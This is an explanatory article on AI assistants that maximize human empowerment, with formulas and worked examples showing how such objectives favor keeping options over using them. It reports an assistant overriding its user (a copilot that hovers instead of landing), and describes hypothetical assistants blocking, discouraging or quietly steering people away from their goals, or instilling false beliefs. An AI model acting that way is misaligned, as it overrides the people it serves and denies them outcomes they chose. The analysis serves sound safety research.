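# Instrumental and consummatory human goals under assistants that maximize empowerment

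## What is an empowerment-maximizing assistant, and which human goals use up options?

An empowerment-maximizing assistant is an AI system that tries to widen the range of outcomes a person can bring about, instead of working out what the person wants and delivering it. Suppose a woman with modest savings asks such an assistant to help her qualify as a nurse and, separately, to help her spend a year at sea. The qualification would let her take jobs, move cities and earn money in ways she cannot now. The voyage would give her the year she wanted but use up her savings. If the assistant measures its help by the options she has afterwards, it has a reason to work hard on the nursing course but little obvious reason to work on the voyage.

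### Building options and using them

Nursing school is an instrumental goal, because a person pursues it for what it makes possible later. The year at sea is a consummatory goal, wanted for its own sake, and attaining such a goal often uses up time, money or options. Many goals are both. A nursing student may love anatomy and also want the salary, and a year at sea teaches navigation. Philosophers dispute how fundamental the distinction is, but it is good enough for sorting the two requests.

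The word "consummatory" comes from the study of animal behavior. In a 1918 paper on instinct, the zoologist Wallace Craig distinguished the appetitive behavior that starts an instinctive cycle, such as searching, from the "consummatory action" that ends it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Craig, Wallace*. The physiologist Charles Sherrington had drawn a similar distinction earlier. Researchers still find the distinction useful but have trouble drawing it exactly, according to the neuroscience review *Medial Preoptic Regulation of the Ventral Tegmental Area*. The philosopher John Dewey contrasted instrumental and consummatory acts in human life. He thought that uncertain conditions push people toward instrumental acts, and that even their consummatory acts then carry some worry about what will follow.

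### Why build an assistant that does not ask what the person wants?

Most research on assistive machines starts from the person's goal. In an "assistance game", a standard formal model, the person and the machine maximize the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues argued in *AvE* (2020) that this inference fails when the machine's list of candidate goals is wrong or too long.

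Their simplest example is a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens that instead, so the person is stuck. A robot that considers only what the person could do would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C and so adds no options.

Du and colleagues also ran the comparison in a simulated grid, where a robot could move heavy blocks that hemmed in a simulated person. In the harder version, with blocks on all four sides, a robot inferring the person's goal from two candidates, one of them correct, got the person there every time. Success fell to 50 percent when the robot treated every square as a possible goal, and to 55 percent when it had two candidates and neither was the true goal. In the failures, the robot was mistaken or unsure about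 the goal and pushed a block onto the square the person was heading for. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, and neither made progress before time ran out. A robot that raises the person's empowerment keeps no list of goals and cannot get stuck this way, though Du and colleagues found goal inference faster, and just as reliable, when the list was short and included the true goal.

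A designer can list every possible goal in a grid of a few dozen squares, but nobody can do so for a human life, and the designer would probably leave out a goal like spending a year at sea. So the case for goal-agnostic assistance, meaning help that neither knows nor infers what the person wants, looks strongest for people with unusual wishes.

Myers and colleagues give another argument for maximizing empowerment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). People often pursue their goals badly, do not know what their goals are, or change them, and a machine that optimizes the wrong reward can do real damage. They compare the assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions rather than picking the best outcome for the child. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot helping a person down a blocked hallway. The robot could carry the person to the far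 end, or it could clear the obstacles and let the person walk. Maximizing empowerment favors clearing the hallway because that gives the person more control over their surroundings.

### Empowerment, in bits

The measure is older than these assistants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for one quantity that any organism might do well to increase. They noticed that sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person for a common reason, which is that each brings more options. To put a number on this they borrowed from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. They treated an agent's actions as the message sent and the state the agent later perceives as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information that the later state can carry about the actions:

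$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \; I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $A$ is a sequence of actions of some fixed length, and $S'$ is the state at the end of it. $p(a)$ assigns a probability to each possible sequence. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much learning the person's actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about $S'$. The "max" means the highest value of $I$ across all possible choices of $p(a)$.

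Suppose a person has eight possible actions, each certain to lead to a different outcome. An observer who considers all eight equally likely needs three yes-or-no answers to identify the outcome, since $\log_2 8 = 3$. Learning the action removes all of this uncertainty, a reduction of 3 bits. No other probabilities for the actions give a larger reduction, because the outcome is most uncertain when all eight are equally likely.

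Each doubling of the number of outcomes therefore adds one bit, while going from eight outcomes to nine adds only about 0.17. Empowerment also drops sharply when actions are unreliable. If each of the eight choices works half the time and otherwise lands at random on one of the other seven outcomes, empowerment falls from 3 bits to about 0.6. Actions that duplicate another action's outcome add nothing. In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues remark that an agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result has no control at all.

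The calculation does not include the value of the outcomes. In the companion paper's example, an agent walking on an open grid can reach any of 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or about 5.93 bits. Adding a box that the agent can perceive and push raises this to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, even if no one has a use for moving it, because the agent now also affects the box's final position.

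An agent's empowerment does not depend on whether it ever uses its options. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the potential to change the world, as distinct from the change an agent actually makes. In *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani stress that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum are used to score a situation and do not govern what an empowerment-driven agent does. A person could have 3 bits of empowerment for forty years and bring about the same outcome every year.

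### Effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues changed this last feature. Their effective empowerment measures the influence of the person's actions as the person and the assistant actually behave, with no search for the best the person could do:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

$\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the "policies", or habits of action, of the human and the robot. At each time $t$, $I$ measures how much the human's current action $a_t$ reveals about $s^+$, the state at a randomly chosen later time. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant times count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the ways events might unfold. Because the formula adds up influence over time, an assistant has reason to act now so that the human will have influence later.

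One motive was practical, since it is hard to estimate what a person could do under some ideal policy but easy to collect samples of what the person does. The two measures can differ, though. If the person with eight reliable options only ever chooses between two of them, at even odds, her empowerment is 3 bits but her effective empowerment at that moment is 1 bit. If she always picks the same option, her effective empowerment is zero.

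The literature does not always distinguish empowerment in the 2005 sense from the 2024 formula. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains effective empowerment with two agents in separate locked rooms, only one of whom has a key, and claims that the agent with the key scores higher even if it chooses not to leave. This is true in the 2005 sense, but under the 2024 formula a key that the agent never tries adds nothing, because differences in the agent's behavior never affect the world outside the room.

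The same feature makes a person who has fully decided what to do look powerless, which seems wrong. Myers and colleagues partly answer this in their theory by drawing the person's reward from a wide range of possible rewards, so that behavior varies because aims vary. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment then sets a lower bound on the average reward people achieve. The proof assumes that every state is reachable in the long run and that possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, although people's real wishes are not spread evenly.

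### Measures that put goals back

The 2005 empowerment formula contains no goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines this omission using a case with four possible goals, seven on-off switches and three time steps. Under one assistant policy, the switches respond to the person, but every route to a goal is blocked. She has eight distinguishable moves at each step (flip one of the seven switches, or none), so her empowerment over three steps is 9 bits. Under the other policy, the switches are frozen and she can reach any goal with certainty, but her empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. An assistant maximizing empowerment would therefore choose the first policy, under which she can reach none of her goals.

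Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, respond with a measure of power built on goals, though still not on the person's own goal. For each goal $g$ that someone might hold, the machine estimates $C_g$, the chance that the person would attain it if she tried, marked down for delay. The estimates then combine into one figure:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

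The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so reliable success at a few goals counts for more than a small chance at many. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, and leaving delay aside, eight goals she could certainly attain again make 3 bits, while eight goals at even odds make 1 bit. The list of goals can at least include a year at sea, along with a nursing post and everything else a person might want, and the machine does not have to estimate which of them she has in mind.

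Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that a completely goal-agnostic approach is enough to make an AI system both safe and useful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

### From the laboratory to the two requests

Assistants that maximize empowerment are still research projects, and as far as published work shows, no company sells one. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) say they believe they were the first to use an empowerment objective to train agents based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Their coding assistant fills in the predictable stretch of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. They tested it with 18 people and present it as a proof of concept.

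The idea appears more loosely in tests of AI assistants. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether assistants support their users' agency, gives high marks to a model that guides a student toward an answer without stating it. This is partly because learning helps people shape the future, which the paper relates to empowerment. A model that scores well would give a nursing student this kind of help with a pharmacology question, but the rationale gives no reason to help someone spend a year on a boat.

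Klyubin and colleagues lean the same way in their 2005 papers. They offer a rule of thumb for someone who does not know what to do: choose what leads to higher status and to more power, money and control. But they recommend keeping your options open only "everything else being equal", and that condition does not hold for the woman with two requests, because she has said what she wants. An assistant that maximizes only empowerment drops the condition. Du and colleagues keep a version of it by adding empowerment, with an adjustable weight, to an ordinary reward, but that reward covers general matters such as avoiding collisions and leaves out the person's goal.

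Even if an assistant with this objective favored the nursing course over the voyage, that would not necessarily be bad for her. She might choose the qualification on reflection, and it could pay for several voyages. The concern is accumulation bias, a systematic preference for building up options over using them, beyond what serves the person. The assistant would show this bias if it helped her through nursing school, then toward a specialist certificate and larger savings, and each time rated some further option as worth more bits of empowerment than the year at sea.

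## How does an empowerment measure score spending, enjoying and finishing?

Whether an assistant prefers the nursing course to the voyage depends on how its score changes when a person uses up an option. Suppose the woman who wants a year at sea wins a travel voucher that never expires. Each month she can keep it or redeem it for one of seven trips. While she holds it, she has eight possible next states: still holding the voucher, or being on one of the seven trips. Each follows with certainty from her choice, so her empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. For simplicity, suppose she has nothing left to choose after a trip. Every later month then has one possible next state, so her empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

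The voucher example and the calculations on it are this reference's own, though the formulas come from published work.

### Keeping the voucher forever

An assistant that plans ahead needs a single score for a whole course of events. Du and colleagues use the standard method in machine learning, a discounted sum, which adds up the scores of all periods and counts later periods for less. If the score contains only empowerment, the sum is

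$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathcal{E}(s_t)$$

where $\mathcal{E}(s_t)$ is her empowerment in month $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a bit next month counts as 0.9 of a bit now, and a bit the month after as 0.81. If she keeps the voucher forever, the sum is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which comes to 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 bits. If she redeems it at once, she has 3 bits in the first month, when she makes her choice, and none afterward, so the sum is 3. Going later falls in between. A trip in the tenth month gives 19.5 bits, and every further month of waiting adds something, so there is never a month in which going scores better than waiting.

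The assistant prefers keeping to redeeming for any $\gamma$ above 0 and below 1, because the gap between their scores, $3/(1-\gamma) - 3 = 3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, is always positive. A lower $\gamma$ makes the assistant more impatient and the gap smaller, but the preference stays the same. At $\gamma = 0.1$, keeping scores 3.33 and redeeming scores 3.

Keeping the voucher scores higher because the sum doesn't count the trip itself. The woman gets 3 bits for being able to go to the beach but nothing for being there, so a week there would score the same as a week in an airport lounge. If the voucher expired at the end of the tenth month, the total would be 19.5 bits whether she used it on the last day or let it lapse.

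Looking further ahead does not change this. Empowerment can cover sequences of actions as well as single ones, but her choices over two months or twenty still lead to the same eight end states. A real person also has other things to choose after a holiday, but these do not change the gap. Suppose the rest of her life gives her 10 bits a month whatever happens to the voucher. Independent choices multiply the number of outcomes, so their bits add, and she has 13 bits with the voucher and 10 without. Keeping it then scores 130 and redeeming it scores 13 + 0.9 × 100 = 103, so the gap is still 27 bits.

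Counting reachable states instead of bits also favors keeping the voucher. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained assistants to maximize the discounted number of states that another agent can reach. By this measure, each month she holds the voucher scores 8, provided she has some chance of taking each trip, and each month after a trip scores 1. Keeping the voucher scores 80 in total, and redeeming it scores 17.

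Franzmeyer and colleagues justify the objective by arguing that being able to reach many states helps with almost any goal, including the goal of avoiding "absorbent" states, which an agent can never leave. A trip with no choices after it is one such state. Their argument is a good reason to hold the voucher while the woman is undecided. Once she has settled on the beach, waiting longer only delays her trip, but the sum still grows by 3 bits a month.

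### Spending that opens options

Now replace one of the seven trips with a language course abroad. Afterward she can study and work in a second language, which gives her 16 options in every later month, or 4 bits. Taking the course at once scores

$$3 + 0.9 \times \frac{4}{1-0.9} = 3 + 0.9 \times 40 = 39$$

This scores higher than both waiting, at 30, and the beach, at 3. So spending lowers the score only when it leaves a person with fewer options than she had. The break-even point here is exactly 3 bits a month at every discount factor.

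The measure therefore distinguishes instrumental from consummatory goals only by what comes after them. A goal that is both gets credit only for its instrumental part. The course scores 39 whether she loves or hates the lessons, and the beach would score more if she learned to sail there.

Most everyday spending lowers this score little, if at all, because the score is the logarithm of the number of options. Someone with 1,024 options has 10 bits. If a purchase uses up 24 of them, she has 1,000 left and loses only 0.03 bits. If the purchase is a bicycle that also lets her reach 100 new places, she has 1,100 options, a net gain of 0.10 bits. An assistant with this objective would have little reason to resist her buying lunch and some reason to help her buy the bicycle.

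People with few options get less of this protection, so the objective penalizes their spending most. Someone with 32 options who uses up 24 loses 2 bits, nearly sixty times as much as the person who started with 1,024.

The logarithm keeps the loss from spending small only when the thing spent was one alternative among many. The voucher in the 13-bit example is different, because the woman could combine it with any other choice. It multiplied her outcomes by eight, so losing it lowers her score by 3 bits however many other options she has. Savings and free time often work the same way, since a person can combine them with most of what they might do.

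Large, lasting commitments are therefore the hard case. In a short passage on safety, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* identifies conflict with a person's own goal as perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment. For example, a family that has a child has far fewer choices of where to go on vacation, yet an assistant shouldn't get in the way of having children.

### Scoring what she actually does

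The calculations so far use empowerment in the 2005 sense. Effective empowerment, which depends on what she actually does, ranks keeping and redeeming differently. Suppose that each month she keeps the voucher with some fixed probability, and otherwise picks among the seven trips at even odds. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives these totals:

| Chance that she keeps it each month | Effective empowerment in total |
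|---|---|
| 0% (she redeems it at once) | 2.81 bits |
| 50% | 2.73 bits |
| 90% | 2.00 bits |
| 99% | 0.58 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

Keeping the voucher forever was the best plan before, but it is now the worst, because a voucher she never redeems adds no bits, just as the key adds none if its owner never tries it.

The 2.81 bits come from the observer's uncertainty about which trip she will pick, not from her taking the holiday. If she has always wanted the beach and goes straight there, the total is 0, the same as if the assistant tears up the voucher. The theory in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* averages over the aims a person might have had, which restores the 2.81 bits when all seven trips are equally likely aims. But the theory's guarantee about reward does not apply to the voucher, because it assumes that every state stays reachable, and she cannot get the voucher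 back after going to the beach.

Published experiments provide little evidence about this problem, because finishing something in them rarely reduces the person's options. In the test grids of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a simulated person who reaches a goal square gets a reward of 1, and a new goal then appears on another open square. The person is as free as before and heads for the new goal.

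In Ellis and colleagues' model, the programmer can accept a suggestion, reject it or finish the program, and finishing leads to a state from which nothing follows. A discounted sum of empowerment would score that state like the beach. But their method trains the assistant to write whatever is predictable, rather than computing such a sum. The last lines of a program are often predictable, so the assistant has no special reason to leave them out.

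### A measure that counts attained goals

The power metric of Heitzig and Potham does give a goal some credit once the person has attained it. They derive the metric from conditions that they think any such measure should meet, beginning with a single goal. A goal is a set of states in which the person has what she wants, such as being on the beach trip. Her capability $C_g$ for that goal is 1 if she is already in such a state. It is 0 if she cannot get to one, and otherwise it lies in between and depends only on her capability in the states that may come next. Together with some technical conditions, this leaves a small family of formulas, from which they pick the simplest:

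$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ attains } g \\ \gamma_h \, \mathbb{E}\,[\,C_g(s')\,] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma_h$, which is below 1, discounts a goal for each period of delay. In a terminal state that does not attain the goal, $C_g$ is 0.

More conditions determine how to combine the goals. All goals count equally and unreachable goals add nothing. Together with two further conditions, this means that the metric must start from a sum over goals. A goal that is certain to be achievable should count for more than the same total capability spread over several unlikely goals, so each $C_g$ must enter the sum through a curve that bends upward. Delaying every goal equally should not change which of two situations gives more power, so the curve must have the form $C_g^{\,\zeta}$, with $\zeta$ above 1. The scores of unrelated parts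 of life should add, which requires a logarithm. The result is the formula given earlier, $I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$.

They argue for setting $\zeta$ to 2 by symmetry. If exactly one of $k$ outcomes will happen and the person decides which, her power is $\log_2 k$. If the outcomes are equally likely whatever she does, her power is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which equals $-\log_2 k$ when $\zeta = 2$.

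To score the voucher, treat each of the eight states as a possible goal, a choice that Heitzig and Potham discuss in an appendix, and set $\gamma_h$ to 0.9. While she holds the voucher, she has already attained the goal of holding it, which counts 1. Each trip is one month away, so its capability is 0.9, and 0.81 after squaring:

$$I_h = \log_2(1 + 7 \times 0.81) = \log_2 6.67 = 2.74 \text{ bits}$$

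On the beach she has attained one goal and can reach none of the others, so her power is $\log_2 1 = 0$.

Credit for attained goals therefore does not raise the beach's score above zero. The metric requires every state to attain at least one possible goal, so she would also get a 1 in the airport lounge. Once she is home, her capability for being on the beach returns to 0, unless the list of goals includes having been there.

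The credit keeps the formula defined on a final trip. An earlier version, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), counted only goals reached in later states. On a final trip that sum would be zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The metric limits accumulation in one respect. Heitzig and Potham assume that people sometimes pick the wrong item from a menu, and do so more often when the menu is long. Past a certain length, adding an option lowers the score because the greater chance of a mistake outweighs the benefit of more choice. They put the best number of options at about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the right one. With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is about six trips, whereas an assistant maximizing empowerment in the 2005 sense would always offer more.

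### Does the story end at the beach?

The figures of 2.74 and 0 bits describe single moments. For the long run, Heitzig and Potham define a further quantity, $L$. With one person, certain outcomes and their remaining parameters at 1, their equation becomes

$$2^{-L(s)} = 2^{-I_h(s)} + \gamma_r \, 2^{-L(s')}$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the assistant's own discount factor and the last term disappears if events end at $s$. It is easiest to read $2^{-I_h}$ as a cost that each month adds. A month with 0 bits costs 1, a month with 2.74 bits costs 0.15, and a lower total cost means a higher $L$. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the long-run scores are:

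| From next month on | Total cost | $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| She holds the voucher indefinitely | 1.50 | −0.58 |
| She is on a trip, and the model ends there | 1.00 | 0 |
| She is on a trip, and months with 0 bits follow indefinitely | 10.00 | −3.32 |

Redeeming scores higher than holding if the model ends at the trip, and much lower if the model continues. The higher score comes from having no later months to add to the loss and has little to do with the trip, so ending the model in the airport lounge would give redeeming the same advantage. The result also depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma_r$ below about 0.85, holding scores higher even when the model ends at the trip. If the model continues with 0 bits, holding scores higher at every discount factor, as it did with the plain sum.

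Heitzig and Potham assume a finite model that never returns to an earlier state, so "indefinitely" here means for a very long time. The designer has to choose where the model ends, and may choose an endpoint for convenience. In this example, that choice determines whether the assistant favors using the voucher.

### Blocking, discouraging and not helping

An assistant that scores the trip badly could stand in its way by blocking it, discouraging it or failing to help with it. Blocking means that she tries to redeem the voucher and the assistant makes the attempt fail. Discouraging means that the attempt would succeed but the assistant makes her less likely to try, for instance by dwelling on the cost. Failing to help means that it leaves her to manage alone and puts its effort elsewhere. The measures treat the three quite differently:

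| Measure | Blocking | Discouraging | Failing to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (2005), summed over time | Lowers the score, if the calculation includes what the assistant will do | Raises the score | Lowers the score only if she cannot redeem reliably alone |
| Effective empowerment | Lowers the score, unless her choice was already certain | Lowers the score once keeping becomes a habit | Lowers the score if help would give her choices more effect |
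| Heitzig and Potham's metric | Lowers the score | No effect if it changes only what she wants | Lowers the score if help would improve her chances when she tries |

A voucher that she can never redeem leads to only one next state, so a full calculation gives it 0 bits in the 2005 sense. Heitzig and Potham's metric also gives it 0, because it calculates her capabilities from what the assistant will actually do. If the assistant would stop every attempt, her capability for each of the seven trips drops to 0 and holding the voucher scores $\log_2 1 = 0$. This is no better than the score for a trip, so the assistant gains nothing by blocking her.

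The protection disappears if the assistant calculates her options as if it won't interfere, but then interferes when she acts. Each month still counts 3 bits, so blocking her forever scores the full 30. Du and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated lunar lander. When they gave empowerment too much weight, their copilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

Taking over can have the same effect as blocking. Suppose the assistant takes charge of the voucher and decides at random each month whether to keep it or redeem it for one of the trips. All eight next states are still possible, so a count of reachable states does not change. But her actions no longer affect which one occurs, so her empowerment is 0. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives this difference as a reason to prefer empowerment to measures of reachability.

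The clearest demonstration of blocking comes from related research on side effects, which aims to stop a machine from doing unnecessary damage during a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, simulated a restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. The machine only had to reach a certain square, and could do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. When its penalty compared the present with the starting state, it took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would have made the starting state unreachable.

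Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by comparing the present with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. The person would have eaten anyway, so the meal no longer counts against the machine. In the voucher case, this change would remove the machine's reason to block a trip that the woman was going to take, but it might not give the machine a reason to leave the trip alone. Their measure, relative reachability, penalizes lost options and ignores gained ones, and a woman whose trip falls through has more options left than one who went. They compare it with attainable utility, which counts changes in both directions and would penalize blocking the trip.

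The 2005 measure's worst incentive is to discourage her from using her options. It ignores whether she ever uses them, so an assistant that talks her out of the beach every month raises the total from 3 bits to 30 without removing any options.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give a definition that can cover this. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. On this definition she can lose power while keeping every capacity she had, for instance if an assistant falsely convinces her that the beach is closed. They applied it to 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. The study covers ordinary chatbot use, so it does not estimate how often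 an assistant trained to maximize empowerment would talk people out of spending.

Effective empowerment penalizes discouraging the woman from spending her voucher, to a degree. Raising her chance of keeping it from 50 to 90 percent lowers the total from 2.73 bits to 2.00. In Heitzig and Potham's metric, the effect depends on how the assistant discourages her. Her capability to go to the beach depends on how she would act if she wanted to go, so hiding the redemption form lowers it, but persuading her to want something else does not. Heitzig and Potham also expect that their assistant might give people false beliefs about how others will behave when those beliefs would help them attain their goals.

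Some delay would be reasonable. Heitzig and Potham find that their assistant sometimes asks for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command, because the command may be a mistake and because waiting leaves the person able to decide for longer. It eventually obeys, since otherwise she could not attain the goal. In their example, the person has a 10 percent chance of error each time she gives or confirms an order, and the assistant asks once and then acts.

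An assistant's failure to help is harder to notice, because some kinds of help do score well. Suppose the redemption form is so confusing that half her attempts fail, though she can always try again. Her monthly empowerment in the 2005 sense is 1.4 bits instead of 3, and her power on Heitzig and Potham's metric is 2.51 bits instead of 2.74. An assistant with either objective has a reason to fix the form. None of the measures gives it a reason to find her a good hotel, unless the hotel adds to what she can do later. If its time is limited, it will spend most of it on the language course.

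The assistant may also withhold help on purpose. Heitzig and Potham expect theirs to give a person the means of harming herself only if it predicts that she probably won't use them, because the harm would reduce her power later. The same reasoning applies to any act that leaves her with fewer options, such as spending her savings on a year at sea, because the metric counts harm only as a loss of options.

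## Have assistants built this way kept people from their goals?

In published experiments, one assistant, a copilot in a simple video game, clearly kept people from their goal. Under some settings, it held the player's spacecraft in the air when the player wanted to land. Other assistants with similar objectives mostly helped people finish what they were doing. But their tasks, such as reaching a square or cooking a dish, use up almost none of a person's options, so they are poor tests of how an assistant would treat a goal that uses up many, such as spending a year at sea.

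### Freeing a trapped person

The earliest of these tests, from 2020, used the grid in which heavy blocks hem in a simulated person. Du and colleagues estimated the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures, counting the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks, and taking the logarithm of that count. A robot that maximized this estimate got the person to the goal in all 100 trials, both when two blocks trapped the person in a corner and when four blocks surrounded them in the middle.

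The person took longer to reach the goal with the empowerment-maximizing robot than with robots that had information about the goal. Starting from the middle of the grid, the person needed an average of 4.8 steps with the empowerment-maximizing robot, 2.57 with a robot that inferred the goal from a list of two, one of them correct, and 1.91 with a robot that was given the goal. A robot without information about where the person is going may well clear the wrong side first.

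Here, the person's finishing hardly conflicted with the robot's objective. A person has fewer moves in a corner than in the middle, so the objective somewhat favored keeping the person in the middle. But the robot could only keep the person out of a corner by putting a block in the way, which would also have removed options.

Du and colleagues also tried an estimate that needs less computation, which measures how widely the sampled futures spread out instead of counting them. With this estimate, the person escaped from the corner and reached the goal in 99 percent of trials, taking 8.79 steps on average instead of 5.24. Errors in the estimate occasionally led the robot to block the goal, which it never did in the same grid with an accurate count.

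### The copilot that would not land

The estimate that needs less computation was fast enough to use with real people. Du and colleagues tested it in Lunar Lander, a game most people find very hard, in which the player fires three thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The assistant, called a copilot, received the craft's position, speed and tilt, along with the player's last 20 inputs, and could replace an input with one of its own. It was not given the location of the flags, though it was rewarded in training for landing between them. One version also received a bonus for empowerment, multiplied by 0.001.

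Twenty people practiced for 25 rounds and then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17 percent of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the empowerment copilot. The empowerment bonus favored slow, stable flight, which gave players time to steer.

Players' impressions of the empowerment copilot were more mixed than their landing results. They agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier, by 6.4 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale. They also rated their control over the craft higher, at 4.7 against 3.6, but that difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. In their comments, players suggested that they had lost some control over the side thrusters in exchange for the extra stability.

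Each copilot had already trained for 500 rounds with a simulated pilot, and a reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference where the work appeared, questioned in a published review whether it learned anything more in 50 rounds with a person. The comparison between 17 and 33 percent holds either way, but training with people may have contributed little to the benefit.

Du and colleagues chose the weight of 0.001 by testing values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and keeping the one that worked best. Larger weights made the copilot prioritize stability more. At the extreme, it overrode the pilot and hovered, as described earlier, which prevented landing.

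The hovering results from how the bonus is calculated. At each step, the computer simulates ten random flights from the craft's current state and measures how far apart they end. The flights end in different places when the craft has some height, because it can drift in many directions, but in nearly the same spot when it is on the ground or about to hit it. Hovering therefore earns the bonus at every step, while landing earns a reward once and ends the round.

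Some invented numbers show where the balance tips. Suppose a landing is worth 100 points, hovering has a spread of 50 at every step, and the discount factor is 0.99. Hovering for a long time then earns

$$\text{weight} \times \frac{50}{1-0.99} = \text{weight} \times 5{,}000$$

This comes to 5 points at a weight of 0.001, so the copilot lands, and 500 points at a weight of 0.1, so it hovers. Landing and hovering score equally at a weight of 0.02.

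The copilot overrides the player for a different reason. The spread of possible outcomes is the same whoever is in control, so the copilot loses none of its bonus by ignoring the player. The same is true of an assistant that takes charge of the voucher. A full calculation of the player's empowerment could remove the incentive to override. It would not remove the incentive to hover, because a craft that has landed has few possible futures by any measure, as does a person who has redeemed the travel voucher for the beach.

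A goal inside a tunnel is a simpler example of the same problem. The person can reach it only by entering a place where they can move in fewer directions, so an assistant that gives enough weight to empowerment has a reason to keep them out.

A good weight was easy to find in the game because rounds are short, anyone can see whether the craft has landed, and a computer can replay the landing thousands of times with each weight. A designer looking for the right weight for a woman choosing between savings and a voyage would have none of these advantages.

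### Blocks and soup

The next attempt, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), replaced the spread of random futures with a learned estimate of effective empowerment. Its assistant learns to predict later states with and without the person's current action as an input. If including the action greatly improves the prediction, the person's choice matters a lot at that moment. The assistant receives a reward for bringing about such moments.

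The tests used the grid from 2020 and harder versions with 5, 7 and 10 blocks. On the original two-block grid, the old and new methods ended up about equal, although the new one learned more slowly. On the harder versions, the new method earned much more reward, and the old one did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The other test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant carried ingredients and dishes while a program trained to imitate people did the cooking. The average rewards in three kitchens were:

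| Kitchen | Effective empowerment (2024) | Inferring the cook's reward | Spread of futures (2020) | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In the cramped room, the 2020 method almost stopped the cooking, earning a reward of 5 where random moves earned 69. The experiment does not show whether the assistant was guarding the cook's options or simply measuring them badly, so this is not clearly a second case of an assistant keeping someone from a goal. The paper attributes the failure to bad measurement, arguing that estimates from sampled futures are unreliable in complex settings. The 2024 method succeeded with a similar objective, which fits that explanation.

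In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the cook put an onion in an empty pot while another pot stood nearly full. The newer assistant added its own onion to the pot the cook had just started. According to the paper, this gave the cook's action more influence over what happened next. It was probably good teamwork, and the method had the highest score in that kitchen, but the assistant followed the cook's lead and showed no sign of prioritizing a finished dish.

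No real people took part in these tests, which the paper lists as a limitation. The simulated cook also gave up no options by serving a dish, since it could then start the next one.

### A family that chooses to have a child

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* includes a warning about a family having a child. Parenthood narrows a family's choices for years, and the parents cannot return to their earlier position, but they may want it more than anything it rules out. The simulated people in the experiments had no goals that combined these features.

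An assistant could work against such a family without forbidding anything. Suppose it manages a couple's money and calendar. It could move their spare income into a fund they can use for anything, search hard for jobs abroad, and put little effort into finding a larger apartment near a school. Each step would have a sensible reason, and the couple might never learn why their plan to have a child kept getting delayed.

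The objective would not necessarily discourage people from having children. A child rules out some vacations but makes possible many things that only parents can do, and the score depends on which of these the designer's model includes. The warning is an argument, not an experimental result, and the paper offers no remedy. A designer could add a large bonus for family life, but would then be deciding in advance what people want, which these assistants are supposed to avoid.

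### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

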